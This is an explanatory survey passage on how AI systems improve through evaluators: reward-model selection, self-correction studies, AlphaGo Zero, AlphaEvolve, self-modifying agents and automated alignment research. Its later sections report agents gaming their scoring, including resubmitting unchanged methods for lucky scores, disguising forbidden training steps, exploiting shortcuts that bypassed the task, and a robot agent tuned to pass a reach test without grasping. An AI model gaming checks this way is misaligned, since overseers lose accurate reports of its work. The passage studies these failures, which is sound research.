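*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than the average answer. All six involved writing code. With the reward model Starling-7B, the top-scoring program of the 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program picked at random. Kwa and colleagues had found that a Starling model of the same size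 gave roughly normally distributed scores. Evidently, you can tell little from the shape of the distribution about whether the best answers get the highest scores.

Gui and colleagues could usually predict these failures from a sample of answers already marked right or wrong. They used half the data to set a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to check whether the limit helped. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with always choosing the best of 32. A loop can therefore test its own evaluator by experiment if it has some reliable outside feedback to compare it with.

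Another remedy is to choose at random among the high-scoring candidates, favoring higher scores, so that no single overestimate decides the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this to models that control robots and reports only a modest benefit. Making the choice too random discards useful information in the scores.

### How much a model can gain from judging itself

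A model can also be its own evaluator. It writes many answers to each question and trains on the ones it approves. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers the model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. It approves 32 of the right answers and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 56 it approves, 57 per cent are right, compared with 40 per cent of all its answers, so the gap is 17 percentage points even though the model approved many wrong answers. If it approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

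After training, the model's accuracy rises by at least the gap minus whatever it loses by reproducing the kept answers imperfectly. If that loss is 3 points, the gain in this example is at least 14 points. This is another case of selection with an imperfect test. The gap is positive if, on every question, the model's approval correlates positively with the answer being right. The model's answers also have to vary, because selection requires different answers to choose between.

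Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models write 128 answers to each question. The gap was close to zero on trivia. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, and judging its own answers raised that score by less than one percentage point. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for recognising the right answer.

Sudoku should be more favourable, because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. On four-by-four puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model got 9 per cent of its answers right, and selecting the ones it approved raised this to 26 per cent. But selection only helps if the model can check a grid, and the smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing from it.

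On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained little or nothing from most ways of judging their own answers, while larger models tended to remove a greater share of their errors. When Song and colleagues used one model to judge another's answers, the gain grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the ability of the model being judged, presumably because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

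Repeating the process brought diminishing returns, and the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to produce even one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to recognise rare correct answers and so settle on common wrong ones. If so, the selection gradually removes the variety of answers it depends on.

Combining several methods of judgement can help if they make different mistakes. The gap was 5.3 points when one small model rated answers as correct or incorrect, and 2.8 when the model reasoned about each answer and scored it. Keeping only the answers that passed both checks raised the gap to 7.7. Still, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists the reliability of self-generated judgements as an open problem for systems that reward themselves.

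Outside feedback can make the gap much larger. An encyclopedia could expose wrong trivia answers that the model cannot recognise. For the Qwen-2 model that got 41 per cent right, perfect checking could add up to 59 percentage points if its attempts included the right answer to every question.

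## Can language models correct their own answers without outside feedback?

In Song and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote many answers to a question and kept the ones it approved. A model can also reread and rewrite a single answer using only the question and its own earlier text, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. This is the case closest to the sceptical argument, because the model relies on the same flawed judgement to write the answer, look for mistakes and fix them.

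### The early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one at first. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 answer questions, review their answers, and answer again using the review. None of the models did better after two rounds than before. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 89 per cent. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round and recovered only slightly after the second.

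Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues reproduced some of them, but only by using the answer key to stop the revision as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions then rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. The key prevented the model from changing right answers to wrong ones and helped it eliminate wrong options. This was outside feedback, and it isn't available for problems that haven't been solved yet.

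Another reported gain from self-correction came from an unclear first prompt. The task was to write sentences using a list of 20 to 30 concepts, but the requirement to use them all was clear only in the request for a revision. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts on its first attempt, and revising lowered that to 75.1 per cent.

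They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to the mathematics problems. With nine responses per problem, this debate reached 83 per cent accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2 per cent.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves on general tasks. Models could usually repair an answer if they had reliable feedback on it, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves.

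The survey made exceptions for tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. A model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. In the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24, it can check a solution by doing the arithmetic.

### Puzzles that are easier to check than to solve

Two years later, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, deliberately chose tasks on which a second look might be useful. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. (Gemini Pro was version 3 on some tasks and 2.5 on others, because the first version became unavailable during the study.)

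The six benchmarks were a set of logic puzzles, the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. On the logic puzzles and word games, the model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer in a single step. On the other two benchmarks, it wrote a separate critique before revising. No one told the model whether its first answer was right.

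The logic puzzles are examples of Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The solver has to make each of several variables true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Take three conditions:

- A or B is true.
- A is false or C is true.
- B is false or C is false.

If a model makes all three variables true, the first two conditions hold and the third fails. Making B false fixes the answer. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations to search, but checking one only requires going through the list of conditions.

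Revision improved every model's accuracy on these puzzles. Mistral Large rose from 35 to 65 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 61 to 83, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76 to 94, DeepSeek V3.1 from 79 to 93, and Gemini Pro from 97 to 100. Stav and colleagues report that revision removed about 66 per cent of errors on average, although the average calculated from their published accuracies is 68.5 per cent. Excluding Gemini Pro, which made only seven errors and corrected them all, lowers the calculated average to about 61 per cent. The models rarely made a correct solution wrong, and four of the five did so on fewer than one puzzle in 200.

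On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains ranged from about one to seven percentage points, and only DeepSeek V3.1's and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's were statistically significant. Flash Lite corrected 31 of its 167 wrong answers but changed 17 of its 33 right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same to 17 of its 22 right answers.

Even many of the corrections may have been luck. If each question had five options, a model that always switched to a different option at random would correct a quarter of its wrong answers. Each of the five models corrected less than a fifth.

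The reasoning collection covers 23 kinds of task. Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy the answers to each kind were to check. The average gain from revision tended to be larger when answers were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Revision raised scores by 16 percentage points on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who has what, and lowered them by four points on film recommendations. Song and colleagues' results for sudoku and trivia fit the same pattern.

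In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7 per cent of the time, which lowered its score. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85 per cent of its clues and improved its score, so frequent revision doesn't always make results worse.

These results don't show how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better models, because Huang and colleagues used different tasks. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with a second independent attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Their revision prompt for the logic puzzles contained no new facts about the puzzle, but it included an instruction to check the conditions one by one, which the first prompt did not, so some of the gain may be due to the people who wrote the instructions. Still, the models found and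 repaired many of their own errors without any information about which answers were wrong, which is more than the sceptical argument implies they could do.

### What repeated revision would do

A model could go on revising its answers for many rounds. Suppose each round fixes a share α of the wrong answers and spoils a share β of the right ones. If a is the share of answers that are right before a round, the share afterwards is

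(1 − β) × a + α × (1 − a).

Accuracy stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it fixes, so that β × a = α × (1 − a). Solving for a gives the level at which accuracy settles:

α / (α + β).

This level doesn't depend on the model's initial accuracy. Revision raises accuracy if the model starts below the level and lowers it if the model starts above. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's accuracy and this level by 1 − α − β.

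DeepSeek V3.1 first got 78.6 per cent of the logic puzzles right and 21.3 per cent wrong (the figures are rounded). Revision corrected 14.5 per cent of all the answers, so α, the share of wrong answers corrected, is 14.5 ÷ 21.3, or 0.68. It spoiled 0.4 per cent of all the answers, so β, the share of right answers spoiled, is 0.4 ÷ 78.6, or 0.005. If these rates held over repeated revisions, accuracy would settle at about 99 per cent. Results for other models and tasks are very different.

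| Model and task | Right at first | Right after one revision | Wrong answers fixed (α) | Right answers spoiled (β) | Would settle near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles | 79% | 93% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 35% | 65% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34% | 35% | 16% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 24% | 19% | 52% | 26% |
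| Mistral Large, multiple-choice reasoning | 28% | 27% | 12% | 35% | 25% |

The formula also helps to explain why GPT-4 did worse after revising its answers to the mathematics problems. It began with 95.5 per cent right, or about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so α would have had to be about 21 times as large as β for it to break even. A model that is already accurate can therefore improve by revising only if it very rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one.

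In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula and tested it on eight older models. They measured how many wrong answers each model fixed and how many right answers it spoiled in one round, then used these rates to predict its accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close. They also gave models a perfect outside check that protected every right answer, which made β zero, and accuracy climbed towards 100 per cent.

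The levels in the table, however, are extrapolated from a single round and assume that α and β stay constant, which may be too optimistic for the logic puzzles. If a model fixes the easy errors first, the remaining ones will be harder and α will fall. In the extreme case, DeepSeek V3.1 might never solve any of the puzzles it failed to fix in the first round, and its accuracy would stay near 93 per cent. Stav and colleagues also ran the models at a setting that makes them give nearly the same response to the same prompt each time, so a wrong answer that passed one review unchanged would probably pass the next.

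### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to repair?

Correcting an answer can involve noticing an error, finding the faulty step and repairing it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on each of these abilities separately, using 500 of the harder grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Right at first | Errors | Errors noticed | Fixed in one revision | Fixed with a hint about the faulty step | Fixed within three rounds |
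|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed more errors than it noticed, which is possible because a model can solve the problem afresh and get it right without recognising its first mistake. GPT-3.5's high score for noticing errors may not reflect an ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100 per cent. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones.

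Li concludes that stronger models make fewer errors but "deeper" ones, which are harder to correct. GPT-3.5 labelled 62 per cent of its own errors as slips in calculation, while DeepSeek labelled about three quarters of its own as misreadings of the problem or mistakes in logic. Rereading would plausibly catch a slip more often than a misunderstanding, but these labels come from the same models whose ability to judge their own answers is in doubt.

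The result for a single revision is weak evidence for this conclusion, because DeepSeek had only 30 errors to fix and fixed five. If its true rate were the other two models' combined 28 per cent, it would do that badly by chance about one time in eight. The gap after three rounds, 20 per cent against more than 60, is much too large to be luck. But only one of the three models was strong, so the gap could reflect something peculiar to DeepSeek. Any mistakes in the answer key would also lower the measured correction rate most for the model with the fewest errors.

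In Stav and colleagues' newer models, the share of errors a model fixes doesn't consistently rise or fall with its strength. On the logic puzzles, the weakest model fixed half its errors and the strongest fixed all of them. On the reasoning tasks without multiple-choice options, the strongest model fixed the smallest share, about 9 per cent, while the others fixed between 14 and 24 per cent. A stronger model's errors may be harder to fix when they come from misunderstanding the question, but an easy check can evidently make up for that.

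GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku fixed fewer errors when they had hints about the faulty step, probably because the models wrote the hints themselves and often identified the wrong step. DeepSeek fixed eight errors with hints and five without, although Li's summary says that hints hurt all three models. Locating an error is hard partly because it may not show until later. If a solution uses the price of a dozen eggs as the price of one, the arithmetic that follows can be correct, and the mistake may show only when the total is absurdly high. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes checking whether each step supports the next one as well as whether it follows from what came before.

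A poor diagnosis can do harm even when the model has been told that its answer is wrong. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B up to five attempts at each of 100 questions, with an outside check to identify failures. The model answered 50 per cent correctly when it could reflect in its own words, but only 38 per cent when it had to assign each failure to one of five categories in a fixed format. This difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. In 96 of its 100 first diagnoses using the categories, the model attributed the failure to the formatting of the answer, so it often used its remaining attempts on the wrong problem.

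### Models trained to check themselves

The models in the 2023 experiments had little or no training in reviewing their own work. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, the score-based training described earlier, to produce models that reason at length before answering. If the score depends on the final answer being right, and checking steps leads to more right answers, the model will learn to check more often. Kamoi and colleagues described OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as one of the first products able to correct itself in this way. It did better than earlier models on difficult mathematics, science and programming, but those results don't show how much of the improvement came from checking and how much from better initial reasoning.

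This kind of training complicates the sceptical argument. Once trained, the model may correct an answer without outside help, but it learned to do so from outside feedback on many earlier answers, and that feedback improved its flawed judgement.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) got a less encouraging result in *More Yap Less Meaning*, which tested eight small models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer, asked it to write a hint that didn't give the answer away, and had it try again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and the three reasoning models gained no more than the others. However, the experiment limited responses to at most 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off models that normally reason at greater length.

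Gemini Pro, a larger reasoning model, also had trouble reviewing its answers in a separate step. Stav and colleagues suggest that it gained less than the weaker models partly because it may already correct itself while working out its first answer. That would explain why it had few errors left on the logic puzzles. But it had many left on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got only about a third of the questions right. On review, it fixed 16 per cent of its wrong answers there and made 27 per cent of its right ones wrong.

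## What have machines already improved by running experiments?

Systems that run experiments have an external check on their errors, which a model reviewing its own answer lacks, and some of these systems have improved enormously. How much they improve, and how far anyone can trust the improvement, depends largely on the evaluator. The rules of a board game are a very dependable evaluator, while tests of a robot in a simulated kitchen have turned out to be much less dependable.

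### A program that taught itself Go

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself. It had no human games to learn from, and its first moves were random (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). A short piece of code can work out the winner of a finished game from the rules, so no misjudgement by the program could turn a loss into a win.

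The program contains a neural network that, given a game position, outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

1. Before each move, the program searches 1,600 times through possible continuations, using the network to choose which ones to explore and to judge where they lead.
2. It plays one of the moves that the search favoured.
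3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's preferences, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search finds that the move works well and devotes 60 per cent of its exploration to it. Training then raises the probability towards 60 per cent. In later games the search starts from a better network, so it explores better moves for the network to learn from. The process is recursive in the sense used here, although people designed the search, the network and the training procedure, and the program could not change any of them.

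The search relies on the network, so it can repeat the network's mistakes, but the results of the games tend to correct them. If the network estimates a position at 0.8 and the program then loses, which is scored as −1, the penalty is the squared difference, (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, and training lowers the estimate for similar positions.

A new version replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it. An equally good version would pass by luck about one time in forty, while a version with a true win rate of 55 per cent would fail about half the time. The test therefore let few bad changes through but rejected many real improvements, though training soon produced another candidate after each rejection.

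After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero's play was superhuman, though people have since found weaknesses in other superhuman Go programs.

This case is awkward for the sceptical argument because the program began with judgement no better than chance. But Go is unusually well suited to learning by experiment. Its rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

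### Programs judged by running them

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs by experiment and selection (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and code that scores it. AlphaEvolve prompts two Gemini language models with earlier programs and their scores, and the models propose edits. It then runs and scores each edited program and stores it in a database, which supplies the examples for later prompts. It usually runs easy tests first so that it wastes little time on broken programs.

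The models can make many bad suggestions without ruining the result, because a bad edit gets a poor score. How much a good score proves depends on the problem, and in some branches of mathematics it can be conclusive. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the textbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Anyone can check the method by algebra, so its correctness doesn't depend on the reliability of the models that proposed it.

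Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a way of scheduling tasks in data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one of the kernels used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. A kernel is a small program for a calculation that the chips repeat constantly. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the system in effect helped to train its own successor.

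The speedup did not help very much, though. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster finishes in about 19 per cent less time. If that saved 1 per cent of the training time, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of it, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. Finishing sooner also doesn't make a model better at writing programs, unless the developers use the savings to train a more capable one. AlphaEvolve performs better with better models, so it could improve itself this way, but only slowly if each saving is 1 per cent.

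People still decided what counted as success, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

The method doesn't seem to depend on anything only Google has. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With the same budget, the system also beat two other open systems on six of nine problems.

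### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve mostly edits other programs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a change will help before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the change and tests whether it helped.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, meaning a language model plus the software that lets it act on files. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive. That agent studied the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The modified agent took a coding test and joined the archive if it still ran and could still edit code.

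The tests came from the benchmarks SWE-bench (repair jobs in existing Python software) and Polyglot (programming exercises in several languages). Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot. The underlying language models did not change, so the gains came from improvements to the software around them, such as better editing tools and ways of handling long texts.

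Luck probably explains only a small part of this. The best of 80 agents will look better than it is, but if all 80 had a true success rate of 20 per cent and each attempted 100 tasks, the luckiest would score only about 30 per cent.

The archive also keeps weaker agents, and each has some chance of becoming the parent of a new version. This addresses the worry that a series of small improvements can get stuck, because a change that is useless now may make a better one possible later. The system did worse when Zhang, Hu and colleagues made it always build on its latest version.

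It also did worse when the original agent made all the modifications. This comparison tests for recursion. If the improved agents had been better at solving the benchmark tasks but no better at modifying agents, the original agent should have made the modifications just as well. The result suggests that gains from some rounds helped produce later ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had expected this because modifying an agent is itself a coding task.

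People chose the tests and wrote the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not change these. The agents could in principle have rewritten the code for training a new language model, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not try this because of the cost.

A successor, *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), separates improvement from testing more strictly on Polyglot. Its agents evolve on ten tasks, and those that solve more than 40 per cent of them are then tested on 50 tasks that were not used in their evolution.

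### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

Running a program's tests is a fairly dependable way to judge it. Legal research has no such tests, so Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, used another language model as the judge. Recursa works through the files of a fictional law firm and writes itself instructions, reusable skills and notes on past failures. A single model attempts the tasks, diagnoses what went wrong and edits this material. It keeps an edit only if the edit fixes failures without causing new ones on a sample of tasks already solved. The model's parameters and the surrounding software stay fixed.

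One task asked for the firm's most recent signed merger or acquisition with a "no-shop" covenant, a promise not to look for other buyers. Before learning, the model could understand such clauses, but it accepted only those headed "no-shop" and picked the wrong deal. Afterwards it also looked for clauses headed "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", read what they prohibited, and found a later agreement that qualified.

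On 100 held-out tasks, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 30 to 55 per cent with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35 to 46 per cent with Qwen3.8-Flash. The average share of requirements met rose much less, from 80 to 84 per cent with DeepSeek and from 83 to 84 per cent with Qwen. The system evidently helped mainly by completing answers that already met most of the requirements.

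There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The 55 per cent comes from DeepSeek's second round of learning. The first round scored higher on the training tasks (51.3 per cent against 48.7) but lower on the held-out ones (48 per cent), so choosing the round by its training score would have given a gain of 18 points instead of 25. Qwen's 11-point difference on 100 tasks could well be luck. A single judge, Qwen3.8-Max, marked both the training and held-out tasks, so the held-out scores would not reveal a consistent error in its marking. Zhu and colleagues had to correct 46 marking criteria themselves that conflicted with the tasks or the source documents.

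### Agents that train other models

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on agents that improved other models by changing their parameters. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and their targets were small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They worked on ten faults:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy);
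- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks);
- following instructions hidden in documents or tool results (prompt injection);
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source does not support (hallucination);
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking;
- concealing uncertainty.

Many of these are flaws of aim, and it was people who had decided that they were faults and chosen benchmarks to measure them.

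For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method and write the code. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked that the code followed the rules, which banned using benchmark questions or having the small model imitate a stronger one. The small model then trained with that method for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result.

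A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed. If a model behaved well in 60 per cent of cases before training and 90 per cent afterwards, the method closed 75 per cent of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven results. A method that scored 90, 90 and 10 per cent on three benchmarks would have a geometric mean of 43 per cent and an ordinary average of 63. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

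The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap. Most methods trained the small model on selected or corrected versions of its own answers. A flawed model's output could therefore be used to improve it, though much stronger agents had designed the training.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner then checked whether the gains were real. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better on almost every fault in conversations with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult situations to provoke bad behaviour. The Petri result is especially useful because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, but did not use Petri scores to select anything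 in this part of the study.

Using several benchmarks proved essential. When the agents worked to raise the score on only one, the improvement did not generalise.

Success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another, either. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an earlier agent that retrains models to reduce faults such as sycophancy. In their tests, training settings chosen for a Qwen model cut a Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 46 to 12 per cent.

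#### How the agents compared with human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, so they could not improve it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy trials, which biases it upward (the winner's curse). The agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only about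 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

The agents could run many experiments cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Starting the agents off with a human idea made no noticeable difference to their results.

A monitoring program and a review by Opus 4.8 identified 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent, in its written reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in the training data or disguised a forbidden step. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault, and none became the reported method. These figures cover only the cheating that the monitors caught.

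#### A weaker model training a stronger one

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a broad index of ability. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent after Anthropic's full training.

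This is the closest any of these studies comes to a model correcting its successor. It suggests that the evaluator and the trainer need not be more capable than the model they improve. However, the agent had used Petri to choose its best attempt, so it was no longer an independent test. Anthropic's full training must also address much more than these ten faults.

### Agents with a strong student and a weak teacher

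Anthropic had given its agents a different problem in April. A model often has to learn from a supervisor less capable than itself, and people may one day be the less capable supervisors of advanced AI. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic used a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student, and asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for the student to learn.

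The score, called the performance gap recovered, is

(student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's best possible result − teacher's result).

If the teacher gets 60 per cent right and the student could reach 80 per cent with perfect teaching, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75 per cent has closed 15 of those points, so it scores 0.75. A student that only equals its teacher scores zero.

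Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. They did best when each began with a different vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

That result came from a set of chat tasks. The best method transferred well to mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and less well to programming, where it scored 0.47, still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made programming performance worse. When Anthropic used its normal training system to try the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic warns that this trial tested one idea with a simple scoring method. Still,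 the agents had apparently learned to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with, and a near-perfect score on those did not predict success elsewhere.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. In programming, where the student had to predict whether some code was correct, an agent realised that it could run the code. That outside feedback would have been welcome in another experiment, but the purpose of this one was to learn from a weak teacher when no better source is available. These entries could not be identified from their scores alone, so the researchers had to find and disqualify them.

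### A robot that kept improving and never finished the job

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that passed many of its own tests and still failed. Coding agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, and later GPT-6 Astra, improved the software of a simulated kitchen robot. They could write new skills and install other models for tasks such as recognising objects. The robot's main job was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. People could repair the software that tested the robot, described its failures and stored the agents' past attempts, but could not write any of the robot's skills.

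The system ran for 123 rounds over several weeks, and 57 of the agents' changes passed its tests. The robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge job and all 256 attempts to put an item in a cabinet. It got an item into the sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but in nine of those 14, earlier steps had failed, and often the object had simply fallen in.

The agents did achieve some things. The condiments were out of the robot's view at the start, but for a while the agents kept adjusting how it ranked the objects it could see. People then corrected the test to report that the target was out of sight. After that, the agents requested a model for choosing where to look, fixed a bug in it and built a skill for looking around, and the problem disappeared.

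Other evaluators gave the agents misleading results. One test counted an object as within reach if it lay inside a sphere of radius 0.85 metres around the base of the arm. The agents' code came to park the robot almost exactly 0.85 metres from the object, which passed the test 276 times but often left the arm unable to grasp anything. Agents also requested new models by filing a note, and for a long time the software recorded these notes as failed code, so later attempts relied on a record that an idea had failed when nobody had tried it.

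The agents could not fix some faults. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one, so the agents wrote more and more geometric rules to compensate, eventually more than 3,000 lines. A model that interprets images and language together identified the shelf correctly in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agents considered using such a model only after a person suggested it, and the robot never used the versions they built.

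The length of the job also hid real improvements. The fridge job takes about fifteen steps. Improving one of them raises the chance of finishing by

(chance of reaching the step) × (improvement in the step) × (chance of completing the rest).

Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 5 per cent of attempts, the agents raise its success at that step by 40 percentage points, and it completes the remaining steps after 10 per cent of successful grasps. The overall success rate then rises by 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one extra success in 500 attempts. In round 118 the agents produced a better grasp, and the improvement persisted in repeated tests, including one on a held-out task. But the robot failed in all of the next 60 attempts at the three jobs. Since most attempts failed early, the agents also had little evidence about the later steps, and 51 of the 57 accepted changes concerned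 perception.

People made 113 repairs to the surrounding software, about twice as many as the agents' accepted changes. In several cases an agent had diagnosed the fault first, when it declined to change a skill and explained why. This is evidence that a stronger agent alone would not have been enough, though Wang notes that it comes from a single run without a control group. He also cannot rule out that another agent or more computing power would have solved the task.

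### The cases side by side

The table is ordered roughly from the most dependable evaluator to the least. "Itself" also covers cases where a system changed only part of itself.

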